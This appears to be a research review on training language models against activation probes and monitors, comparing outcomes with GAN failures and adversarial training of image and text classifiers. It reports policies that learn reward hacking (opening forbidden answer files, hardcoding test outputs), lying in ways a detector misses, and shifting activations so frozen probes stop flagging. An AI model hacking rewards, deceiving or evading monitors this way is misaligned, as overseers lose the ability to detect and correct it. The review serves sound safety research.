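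These monologues are the closest result to mode collapse in the harmfulness studies. The scorer is fixed, as in the GAN argument, and the reward has no margin beyond which further improvement stops raising it. A KL penalty should limit the effect, but this one covered only ordinary, harmless exchanges, so nothing directly held the policy near its starting distribution on harmful prompts.

### Direct penalties and rewards against reward hacking

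Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, compared the two routes on a task that rewards the unwanted behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B wrote programs for competition problems and could earn the reward for passing the tests by exploiting flaws in the testing program. It almost never did this at first, but ordinary reinforcement learning made the cheating frequent. This is a harder test than the harmfulness studies, in which no task reward favours harmful replies.

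Ustaomeroglu and Qu's main monitor uses a method called Representational Effective Theory (RET). RET passes the whole sequence of activations so far through a small network, whereas a linear probe scores each activation on its own. The network compresses the sequence into a few numbers and learns to predict how those numbers will change. One of the numbers serves as the score for reward hacking. They fitted the monitor before any hacking had appeared, using solutions that another language model had written to depict honest and dishonest work, and then froze it. On the released version of the model that had learned to cheat without a monitor, RET ranked the hacking tokens with an AUROC of 0.995.

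They trained under seven conditions, each with three random seeds and 720 steps. One had no monitor. Two changed the reward, using either RET or a linear probe. Four added a direct penalty with gradients through the monitor, which was a linear probe, a difference of means, or one of two versions of RET. For the main version of RET, the penalty on a token with raw score $u$ was

$$\begin{cases} \log(1 + e^{u}) & \text{if } \sigma(u) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

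The slope of the upper expression is $\sigma(u)$, so the tokens the monitor scores highest get the largest gradient. Unlike the original GAN loss, the penalty therefore does not saturate on bad samples. The slope drops abruptly to zero below the threshold, so a token with a score of 0.51 gets a slope of 0.51, while one with a score of 0.49 gets none.

Both RET penalties kept hacking low for roughly the first 300 steps. After that, the main version failed in all three runs, while the other version kept hacking near zero in two runs and failed in the third. The linear probe and difference-of-means penalties each failed in all three of their runs. In total, direct penalties failed to prevent hacking in 10 of 12 runs. When either monitor was used as a reward, hacking stayed near zero in all six runs, and the models solved more new problems honestly than the model trained without a monitor.

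Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the original monitors on each trained model at step 720, as the model read 278 known hacking solutions and 275 others. A monitor flags a solution if at least 20 of its tokens score above a cutoff, which is 0.7 for RET. After training with direct penalties, none of the four monitors flagged any solution. This included the two runs where hacking had stayed low, so a monitor's failure doesn't show that hacking has returned. After training with the reward, the monitors still flagged nearly all the hacking solutions.

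After the direct penalty, however, the main RET monitor still ranked tokens almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.993. The scores had fallen below the alarm threshold, so lowering the threshold might have restored the alarms, at least for supplied text like this. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test whether recalibrating or refitting the monitor during training would have prevented the hacking from returning.

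### Where the results disagree

The studies agree that backpropagating a penalty through a frozen detector is unreliable and that some detector can still read the concept afterwards. They also agree that using the score as a reward does far less damage to the original monitor, but they disagree about what that damage consists of.

| Experiment | Original detector's AUROC without the gradient | With the gradient | New linear probe, with the gradient |
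|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Wehner and Fritz | 0.974 | 0.942 | 0.973 |
| Harmfulness after 50 updates, Fel and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Reward hacking with RET, Ustaomeroglu and Qu | 0.995 | 0.992–0.993 | not reported |

In the toxicity and reward-hacking experiments, the scores changed but mostly kept their order. The same pattern seems to hold for the first five steps of frozen-probe training in the study by Libon and colleagues. In the experiments by Fel and colleagues, the scores did not keep their order.

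One likely reason is the score at which each penalty stops. The hinge pushes tokens until they score $-1$, the score the probe is trained to give harmless tokens, so harmful tokens end up among the harmless ones. The RET penalty stops at 0.5, and most honest tokens probably score well below that, so hacking tokens can avoid the penalty and still rank highest. The choice of prompts may matter too. Libon and colleagues penalised replies to both harmful and harmless prompts, which can move both groups together, while Fel and colleagues penalised only replies to harmful prompts. No study has varied the stopping score and the choice of prompts separately.

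The two harmfulness studies also differ on how well refitted probes work. Mistral's harmfulness on ClearHarm ended at 0.06 in the first study and 0.21 in the second. Fel and colleagues found that strong penalties brought Mistral's harmfulness below 0.05, but only in copies that refused too many safe prompts or lost too much utility. Their stricter selection rule may explain much of the gap.

### Which GAN failures appear

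Gradients did vanish, but because the detector had stopped working, whereas in a GAN they vanish because the discriminator is too good. Once the policy had crossed a frozen probe's margin, dropped below RET's threshold or pushed tokens beyond the length limit, the behaviour could continue without a penalty. Gradients did not vanish at high scores, because all three studies used penalties that keep a strong slope there. Libon and colleagues also replaced the hinge with cross-entropy, which still gives a weak gradient on tokens that are already safe, and the results hardly changed.

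Non-convergence is harder to find. The updated probes' directions rotated substantially, but harmfulness fell and stayed low in the selected runs, and new probes worked at almost every step and layer. Cycling would have produced repeated failure and recovery, although training of 30 or 50 steps may be too short to complete a cycle. Hacking returned after about 300 steps in the runs with direct RET penalties, but those monitors were frozen, so the model and monitor could not have been adapting to each other.

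There is little evidence of discriminator overfitting. Every refit reused the same 1,500 completions, which seemed risky, but new probes fitted to such data did about as well on held-out examples as probes on the untrained model. The direct test would be to compare a training probe's accuracy on its own examples with its accuracy on the policy's latest replies, but none of the studies reports this gap. Mode collapse appeared in the text only after long training or in the broken replies, and it was at least as clear under the frozen-copy reward as under the gradient. With a gradient through a frozen probe, the policy could move its activations and keep writing much the same text, an easier option that no GAN generator has.

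## Language models trained with the monitor's score as reward or label

When no gradient passes through the monitor, a policy that loses reward for cheating can learn either to do honest work or to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Experiments on cheating, false claims, lies and toxic replies show which conditions favor each outcome, and how well the monitor works after training.

### Cheating on a number puzzle

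Fel and colleagues used a puzzle called Countdown, in which cheating is the easiest way to earn the reward. Qwen3.5-9B reads some numbers from a file and submits arithmetic expressions that must reach a target. The prompt gives only an interval that contains the target. A second file contains the target itself, and the instructions forbid the model to open it. A policy that succeeds on attempt $n$ earns

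$$r = 0.8 + \frac{0.2}{n}$$

and one that never succeeds earns nothing. Success on the first attempt is worth 1, and on the third about 0.87. The target is always the lowest number in the interval, though the prompt doesn't say so. The policy can therefore earn the full reward either by opening the forbidden file or by noticing this pattern.

The penalty came from a direction in the layer 19 activations. One version used a logistic probe fitted to the base model's permitted and forbidden file accesses, and another used a difference of means between honest and cheating solutions to unrelated programming tasks. An episode's score was its highest value at any token, standardised within a group of 32 episodes. At full strength, an episode one standard deviation above the group average lost 0.4 of its reward. The penalty weakened when the task rewards in a group varied less than they did at the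 start of training, so it couldn't dominate a group in which every episode earned about the same.

Without a penalty, the share of episodes in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving (solving without opening the file) fell to zero. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference. Every version of the real penalty nearly eliminated peeking within about ten updates, and honest solving reached 96% to 98%, averaged over three seeds. Discarding the episodes with peeking before each update worked in only one of three runs. Some of the honest solutions may rely on the pattern in the intervals.

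That pattern does not help in chess. Fel and colleagues tested the trained policies, without further training, on 512 chess puzzles, again with a forbidden file that contained the answer.

| Policy | Opens the forbidden file | Solves without opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Trained on Countdown without a penalty | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the policy's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
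| Penalty from a separate frozen model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

Some of this improvement comes simply from not peeking. The untrained model left the file closed in only 70% of puzzles and solved 26% of all puzzles that way, a success rate of about 37% when it didn't peek. A policy that only stopped peeking would therefore solve about 37% of all puzzles, if the others were no harder. The trained policies did better than that, so they also seem to have become better at this kind of task. The frozen model was Qwen3.6-35B, which is much larger than the policy, and its size may account for some of its advantage.

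The original probe lost much more accuracy when gradients passed through its score. Fel and colleagues had each trained policy read episodes written by the base model, then measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on cheating and on honest examples. Guessing gives 0.5. After 150 updates, the original probe had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57 when gradients passed through the score, but only to between 0.87 and 0.90 when they did not. A new linear probe reached 0.97 or 0.98 in every case. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, so these numbers don't show whether the original probe's scores all shifted together or the probe got worse at ranking the examples.

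The Countdown version with gradients also stopped the peeking, whereas most of the direct penalties that Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested on competition programming eventually failed. One likely reason is that the Countdown version both differentiated the score and subtracted it from the reward. The subtraction pushed the policy to change what it wrote even as its activations moved away from the probe.

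### False claims and a frozen reader

Prasad and colleagues used probes on a frozen model to reduce hallucinations, meaning false factual claims, in long answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied the labels for the probes. The policy's reward for its response to a flagged claim was the product of three scores. The frozen base model gave one score for whether the response was readable and another for whether it was on topic, and a probe on that model's activations estimated whether the retraction or correction was good. Because the scores multiply, an unreadable correction earns little even if its probe score is high.

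The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, using the best of 32 sampled responses to each flagged claim. It has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The policy makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections resolve false claims, after subtracting any new errors | 13 |

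Only the 10 points measure how the trained policy writes without the monitor. The others require the monitor to run while the model answers, and much of their effect does not depend on training. When Prasad and colleagues gave the untrained model the same monitor and put its corrections in the answer, hallucinations fell by roughly 31%. The trained policy had about the same reduction when its corrections were left out of the answer.

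The trained policy's answers contained an average of 63.4 checkable claims, compared with 63.6 before training, so the 10-point improvement did not come from saying less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini rated the trained policy's answer better 50.9% of the time. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and nine other benchmark scores changed by at most one point.

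The monitor caught 56% of the trained policy's false claims. Of those, the policy corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%, so it corrected or properly retracted about a third of all its false claims.

The probes that graded corrections also worked on the trained policy. Prasad and colleagues used them to select the best of 32 responses, once with activations from the base model and once with activations from the trained policy. The rates of successful retraction and correction were essentially the same. The test used one seed, and it shows only that the probes still rank alternative responses well, not that a fixed threshold would still work.

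Low cost is a large part of the appeal. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so any systematic mistakes it makes could inflate the measured improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked many labels by hand. They also think it plausible that a policy would learn to evade the probes under further optimisation.

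### How strong the penalty must be

Jiang and colleagues tested a range of penalty strengths on Qwen3-8B, which wrote programs and could see the tests but not edit them. The prompt said that printing the expected outputs would count as success. Under a neutral prompt, the model took such shortcuts in only 0.9% of attempts, so the experiment concerns how to train a model that cheats readily. The reward is

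$$R - \lambda\psi$$

where $R$ is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and $\psi$ is the score from a fixed activation monitor, between 0 and 1.

Suppose the monitor scores every shortcut 1 and every honest program 0. A successful shortcut then gets a reward of $1-\lambda$, and an honest program that fails gets 0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the shortcut gets 0.5, so training still favors it over an honest failure. With $\lambda = 2$, it gets $-1$, so training favors the honest failure. The model often cannot solve the problem honestly, so the choice is often between these two outcomes.

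The table shows results on 60 held-out problems, averaged over the first 120 training steps. Some training problems had an incorrect visible test, which only a shortcut could pass.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Cheating share of passing programs | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

At a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1$, a detected shortcut and an honest failure both earn about 0, so only honest successes clearly earn more than the shortcut. In six runs that continued at this weight, cheating had disappeared by steps 260 to 360. Even a very accurate monitor can fail to change behaviour if its penalty is too small.

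The probes kept working when the penalty was strong. When Jiang and colleagues used the average of the eight highest token scores with $\lambda = 10$, the lowest AUROC they reported on the policy's own passing programs was 0.94, late in training. Only 36 of those programs cheated, and the confidence interval ran from 0.79 to 1.00. In their other settings with this monitor, the AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, cheated in 95.9% of its passing programs without a penalty and 4.0% with one. Its monitor ended with an AUROC of 0.993. Because the trained policies wrote these programs, the results show that the monitor works on the policy's new output as well as on old text.

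To see whether training had changed how the models represent cheating, Jiang and colleagues had the base model and 71 trained policies read the same 319 programs. They compared cheating programs with honest ones using a lens, a method that translates activations into word probabilities. Over the program text, the difference between cheating and honest programs in the trained policies had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the same difference in the base model. A cosine of 1 would mean the direction had not changed. The lens came from the base model, so it might miss changes that it can't translate into words.

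### Detectors with blind spots

Jiang and colleagues also trained against a detector that uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs in the final program. As a penalty with $\lambda = 10$, it reduced cheating at first. But by step 240, its AUROC on the policy's own passing programs had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheating was back to 46% of passing programs. The detector had relied on wording that often accompanies cheating but is not needed for it.

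An activation probe not used in this training still flagged 96% of the cheating programs. Similarly, Pathak and Dufour found that image classifiers of a different design caught many of the fakes that had fooled the classifier used in training. A penalty based on 22 features of the code and tests stayed effective for 240 steps, with 1.2% cheating and an AUROC of 0.98, so the detector's weakness was not simply that it read text.

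Cundy and Gleave measured the effect of blind spots more systematically. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a lie that contradicts the facts. In one example, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks the app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. Their simulated labeller preferred the lie to the truth about 73% of the time when the lie detector missed the lie, but only about 5% of the time when the detector caught it. They moved the detector's threshold to vary its sensitivity, the share of lies it catches, with higher sensitivity causing more false alarms.

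Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lied in 8% of its answers after training with GRPO and a detector that caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. The change was abrupt, with most policies becoming deceptive once the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies.

That threshold is surprisingly high. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the labeller prefers a randomly chosen lie to the truth with probability

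$$0.05\,t + 0.73\,(1-t)$$

This exceeds one half only when $t$ is below about 0.34. A policy that couldn't tell which lies the detector would catch should therefore become honest with any detector that catches more than about a third of them. The GRPO policies became deceptive at twice that sensitivity, so they must have learned which lies were likely to pass. Almost all the lies from the policy trained with the 57% detector scored below the detector's threshold, which fits this explanation.

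Many of those lies still scored well above the truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

The outcome also depended on the weight $\beta$ of the KL penalty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies when $\beta$ was below 0.05, and the share of lies approached zero as $\beta$ increased. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, $\beta$ mattered much less. The reference model had first been trained on the answers that the labeller preferred, and by the formula above about three quarters of these were truthful at a sensitivity of 70%. A strong penalty kept the trained model close to this reference and therefore mostly honest. It would not protect against lying if the reference model were already deceptive.

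When Cundy and Gleave replaced the reward model with one that learned the underlying rewards directly, policies generally lied more at the same detector sensitivity. A better reward model gives the policy more information about which lies the detector misses. This is reason to doubt that stronger models will make the method safer, although detectors also tend to improve as models grow.

The exact thresholds probably depend on the setting. The study used one dataset and a simulated labeller, and it trained and tested its detector on similar examples. Its policies started from models already trained to be honest. Each result comes from at least two seeds. GPT-4o judged whether answers were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

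### Labels for existing replies

With DPO, the policy learns from a fixed set of answers and gets no feedback on whether a new kind of lie would pass. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, DPO policies lied less than 25% of the time at realistic sensitivities, and the rate rose gradually as the detector became weaker. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, the policy lied in 15% of its answers. By the formula, the labeller preferred lies 17% of the time, so the policy had learned roughly how often to lie, apparently without learning which lies to choose. Changing the KL weight made no significant difference.

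Wehner and Fritz used DPO to reduce toxic replies from Gemma-3-1B. They labelled pairs of replies with one probe, the average of ten probes, or a text classifier, and tested each trained model on 100 prompts. They measured AUROC for the probes that had supplied the labels, two held-out probes fitted on other data before DPO training, and two new probes fitted after it.

| Source of the labels | Toxic replies | AUROC, labelling probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
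|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of the replies were toxic. Training with the probes' scores lowered this rate slightly less than training with the text classifier's scores, which is unsurprising because the classifier labeled the data used to fit the probes and scored the final replies.

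The preference labels worked better than the same study's supervised penalty, which had little effect on toxicity. The comparison is uneven because the supervised runs trained on toxic comments, which raised toxicity, while DPO trained on the model's own replies and lowered toxicity. The labelling probes also had a higher AUROC after DPO than the training probes had after the supervised penalty.

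Surprisingly, the text classifier's labels damaged the probes the most. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to tell apart replies with high and low probe scores favours keeping the features behind those scores. That is possible, but every condition ran with a single seed, and toxic replies were rare after training, which probably left few positive examples for measuring AUROC. The gap between one probe and ten, which had nearly the same toxicity, may also be partly noise. The safer conclusion is that labelling pairs with a probe did little harm to that probe.

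### When one answer suits every prompt

A penalty can also stop the model from doing useful work. Jiang and colleagues compared their monitor with a self-report probe, which reads the model's activations after the added question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes". They continued ten pairs of runs with $\lambda = 10$, using only training problems with correct tests.

| Training step | Honest passes, activation monitor | Honest passes, self-report probe | Empty submissions, self-report probe |
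|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 24.3% | 18.5% | 41% |
| 240 | 26.7% | 7.2% | 74% |
| 360 | 21.8% | 2.2% | 90% |

Cheating had almost disappeared in both groups, but the policies trained against the self-report probe increasingly submitted no program. Between steps 61 and 120, the probe's false alarms reduced the reward for their honest passing programs by an average of 1.99, compared with 0.05 under the activation monitor. Passing added just 1 to the reward, so an empty submission scored better on average than an honest passing program if the probe didn't flag it.

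The self-report method itself did not cause the decline. A similar probe fitted to more complete labels showed no such decline, and honest passes were at 26.2% over steps 260 to 360. Runs also varied widely. In one run with the activation monitor, every submission was empty at step 120, but only 27% were empty at step 360. Another run ended with 98% empty submissions.

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, answers were varied and fluent at the usual KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$. When they weakened the penalty to $\beta = 0.001$, every answer followed the same template, with a few words changed to suit the question. The GAN argument about a fixed discriminator predicts this uniformity when the KL penalty is weak. The empty programs are a more extreme case, since the output no longer depends on the problem.

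### A probe with no signal

A monitor's score can also be low because the monitor isn't working. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming problems with one visible test each, which the model could pass by hardcoding the expected answer. Hidden tests showed when a program passed the visible test without solving the problem.

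Before training, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.775 on 256 programs, half of them reward hacking, when it read the activation at the end of the code. Its average score was 0.80 on the hacking programs and 0.46 on the others. During training, however, the software added the same self-report question and answer that Jiang and colleagues used, and the probe read the activation after them, where nobody had validated it. Its score there was about $10^{-9}$ from the first recorded step to the last.

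In all three runs, 95% to 97% of the final programs hacked the reward, compared with 98% in a run without a monitor. The monitor's score was already near zero when training began, so the policy had no penalty to avoid and the hacking was not evasion.

Training used the probe both as a reward and through a differentiated term, but neither had any practical effect. A score of $10^{-9}$ corresponds to a raw score of about $-20.7$, where the saturation formula gives a slope of about $10^{-9}$, too small for the differentiated term to matter. A reward difference of a billionth between programs is also negligible compared with the reward for passing the test.

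Zhou and Tao later applied the same probe at the end of the code in the trained policies, where its average score was between 0.58 and 0.68. The probe did produce a signal at the position they had validated, but this doesn't show that a penalty based on it would have stopped the hacking. The model trained without a monitor averaged 0.75 at that position. Since the penalty was almost zero, the difference is probably ordinary variation between runs. A similar drop in another experiment could easily be mistaken for an effect of training against a probe.

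Checking the probe's scores on the first batch of training outputs would have revealed the problem. An offline AUROC is informative only if the probe reads the same position in the same kind of text as it will during training.

### GAN failures without a gradient

Mode collapse is the GAN failure mode that most clearly carries over when the monitor supplies only a reward. It appeared as empty programs, answers built from one template, and repetitive moralising in the long harmfulness runs. In each case the scorer was fixed, and either the KL penalty was too weak to preserve variety or the monitor penalised good work. The GAN argument covers these cases well, but it is less useful for the Countdown runs and the successful coding runs, where the best response to the monitor was to do the task honestly.

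The probe in Zhou and Tao's experiment, which was not purely a reward experiment, had a problem loosely similar to vanishing gradients in GANs. The mathematics of saturation is the same, but this probe saturated because its input was an activation unlike those in its training data. The weak penalties in the coding experiments are a separate problem, because their signal reached the policy but was smaller than the reward for cheating.

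The detectors were fixed, so non-convergence was not expected, and it did not appear. There is also no clear case of discriminator overfitting. The word-frequency detector had worked on problems it had not seen before, so it had not merely memorised its training examples. It failed on the policy's later programs because what it had learned no longer held once the policy changed. Pathak and Dufour's frozen image classifiers failed in much the same way, and they are a better guide to this result than any of the four standard GAN failures.

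## Experiments on classifiers trained against an adversary

The GAN and policy experiments used a classifier to improve another network, whereas adversarial training is meant to improve the classifier itself. The adversary supplies inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A monitor refitted during training is in a similar position to that classifier, so we may learn more about refitting from the failures of adversarial training than from those of GANs.

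### The minimax problem

Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task of training a classifier to resist such changes as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\delta$ a change to the image and $L$ the classifier's loss. The set $S$ contains the allowed changes, which for CIFAR-10 could move each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The inner maximization finds the allowed change that gives the highest loss on each image, and the outer minimization trains the classifier on the changed images with their original labels.

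For each batch, the training program searches from a new random starting point for a change to each image that maximizes the classifier's loss, then updates the classifier. By a classic theorem, if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum, the gradient at that maximum is a valid direction for updating the classifier to reduce its worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but the loss on changed images fell steadily in practice. To test the search, Mądry and colleagues repeated it from 100,000 random starting points for several images. The losses it reached were tightly clustered, with no outliers, although there may still be worse changes that a gradient-based search cannot find.

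The resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of unchanged CIFAR-10 test images, and 45.8% under the strongest adversary tested. Ordinary training gave about 95% on unchanged images, so training for robustness lowered that accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

The formula resembles the GAN objective, but the adversary here has no weights. It starts from scratch for every image, so it can't unlearn an old attack or cycle with the classifier, as a trained adversary can. The limit on $\delta$ also means the right label is always known, because a slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

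In adversarial training, the classifier is in the outer position of the min-max formula, where a GAN has its generator. A GAN's generator can collapse when the discriminator responds too weakly to it. Similarly, a classifier's training loss can fall just because its adversary is weak.

Resisting an adversary takes a larger network than classifying ordinary images. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong adversary, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training made them accurate. This is a concern for probes, which are usually linear. For example, suppose two harmful replies have activations (0, 0.2) and (4, 4.2), and a harmless one has (2.2, 2). A straight line separates them, since the second entry is larger than the first only for the harmful replies. Now suppose an adversary can move each entry by up to 0.5. A straight boundary with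 both harmful replies on one side must also have their midpoint, (2, 2.2), on that side, but the adversary can move the harmless reply to that point. No linear probe can resist this adversary, although a curved boundary could.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that too much adversarial training can make a classifier less robust on test images. The classifier's loss on adversarially changed training images kept falling, but after a certain point its error on changed test images rose. They named this robust overfitting. The table compares the checkpoint that was most robust on test images with the final checkpoint.

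| Dataset | Error under attack, best checkpoint | Error under attack, end | Ordinary error, best checkpoint | Ordinary error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the first three datasets, ordinary test error fell slightly while robustness got worse, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem. The ImageNet figures at the end of training varied a lot between epochs (passes through the training data).

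The best simple remedy was to stop training early. With 1,000 held-out images to choose the stopping point, a smaller CIFAR-10 network had an error of 46.9% under attack. Without early stopping, the best augmentation method gave an error of 48.8%, and penalties on the size of the weights gave at least 53%. Rice and colleagues clearly improved on early stopping only when they added 500,000 images labelled by another classifier. The best checkpoint then had an error of 40.2%. Larger networks were more robust overall but still overfitted. Early stopping also made the 2017 method about as good as nearly all of its successors, which suggests that much of their apparent improvement came from when researchers stopped training.

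Overfitting in robust classifiers closely resembles discriminator overfitting in GANs. In both cases a network memorises a finite training set, and more data helps. Augmentation let StyleGAN2 train well on small datasets, but for robust classifiers it was no better than early stopping. An overfitted discriminator harms the generator by giving it worse gradients, while overfitting in a robust classifier harms the model that is meant to be used.

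*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) traces part of the trouble to the objective. Whether an answer is right or wrong gives no useful gradient, so the classifier and the adversary both use a smooth loss instead. Suppose one change to the input leaves the true class with a probability of 0.4 and two other classes with 0.3 each. The loss is $-\log 0.4 \approx 0.92$, and the answer is still right. Another change gives the true class 0.48 and a wrong class 0.52. The loss is only 0.73, but the answer is wrong. An adversary that maximises the loss picks the first change and misses the error. The paper proves that substituting the smooth loss voids the guarantees of adversarial training. Its own method gives the two sides different objectives, matches the robustness of the standard method and does not suffer from robust overfitting. The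 thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes the same position.

### Sudden collapse under a one-step adversary

Adversarial training takes several times as much compute as ordinary training because it includes a search for input changes that fool the classifier. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that an adversary that takes a single gradient step can work about as well as a longer search, or fail completely, depending on small details. They tested each CIFAR-10 classifier against a much stronger, 50-step adversary.

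| Adversary during training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under the strong adversary |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| One step from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step from a random start, slightly larger step | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step from a random start, double-size step | 86.1% | 0.0% |
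| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

In these failures, a reasonably robust classifier lost all its robustness within a couple of epochs. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. The random start does not always prevent it. When Rice and colleagues trained for longer with the recommended step size, the classifier still collapsed, and they had to use a smaller step.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes one such run. Around epoch 13, accuracy under a stronger adversary suddenly dropped, while accuracy under the one-step adversary used in training jumped, on both training and test images. The paper points out that the classifier has overfitted to the weak adversary, not to the training data, so testing on held-out images doesn't expose the problem. Testing against a stronger adversary does, even on training images. Wong and colleagues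 found that testing a single batch this way at the end of each epoch was enough to detect the problem.

One suggested explanation is that the one-step adversary fails because its changes lack variety. A single step from the original image changes each colour value by the full allowed amount or not at all, so the classifier can become robust to those changes while remaining vulnerable to intermediate ones. The full explanation is unsettled. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews many remedies and reports that they do not adequately explain the mechanism. *SORA* (2026) still includes one-step training as a baseline, to test whether other methods avoid the collapse.

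Part of the similarity to mode collapse is only in the wording. A collapsed GAN generator has lost variety it could have produced, whereas the one-step adversary never had much. The causes are more alike, because in both cases the outer player gets ahead of an inner player that responds too weakly. In BigGAN, for example, slowing the discriminator caused immediate collapse. That collapse was obvious in the images, but the failure with a one-step adversary looks like success until someone uses a better test.

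### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how a classifier can do well against a weak adversary without becoming robust. One-step training can reach a low training loss in two ways. In the first, no small change to an image causes a large loss. In the second, called gradient masking, such changes exist, but the loss surface bends so sharply around each image that a single gradient step does not find them. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) also attributes the sudden collapse to gradient masking.

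Tramèr and colleagues found that training an ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, against a one-step adversary made the adversary less effective at finding image changes that cause errors. The training cut the classifier's error under that adversary from 69.6% to 26.6%, close to its 22.0% error on ordinary images. However, changes computed on other networks raised the error to as much as 40.8%, and a slightly different one-step search raised it to 64.8%. The original one-step search reached 19% of the loss that a longer search could find on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The changes it produced on the adversarially trained network were also less effective against ordinary networks.

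The adversarially trained classifier's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary classifier's (0.17 versus 0.10), but they pointed in an unhelpful direction. The problem was therefore different from vanishing gradients, the obvious GAN counterpart.

Gradient masking is more like circumvention. Tramèr and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, since the classifier reaches a low loss by spoiling the search meant to test it. A policy that shifts its activations away from what a frozen probe detects spoils the probe's test in a similar way. A nonlinear probe could also mask its own gradients in activation space, but a linear probe can't, because its score has the same gradient everywhere.

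To fix this, they took some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, so that the classifier could not influence how hard those examples were. This reduced the worst error on images altered using other networks from 40.8% to 34.0% for Inception v3, and from 34.5% to 27.0% for a larger network. Error on ordinary images rose by 1.6 and 0.4 percentage points, respectively. Longer searches using the classifiers' own gradients could still fool them. Most of the benefit came from separating the adversary from the classifier, and greater variety added only a little. Fel and colleagues' frozen-copy reward relies on the same kind of separation.

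Tramèr and colleagues also considered using a trained generator as the adversary, as in a GAN. They expected it to need careful tuning, because either network could overpower the other.

### An early text classifier

Text has no natural equivalent of changing a colour value by 8. Replacing one word can turn a harmless sentence into a harmful one, so a person or another model has to check the label of every new example. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, paid contractors to check the labels. In their experiments, a language model continued short stories, and a classifier filtered out continuations in which a character was injured.

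Ziegler and colleagues started with 166,210 labelled examples and ran three rounds of adversarial training. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples to fool the classifier. A language model then paraphrased these into 12,514 more, and contractors used a software tool to write another 4,904. After each round, Ziegler and colleagues trained a new classifier on all the kinds of adversarial example collected so far, keeping the total number of examples constant.

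| | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test data | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

After adversarial training, the contractors took about twice as long to find a failure, but they still found failures within an hour. The training did not increase false alarms, though the threshold was so strict that the classifier already rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations before adversarial training. The ordinary test set could not have shown the gain in robustness, since each classifier missed two or three injuries on it.

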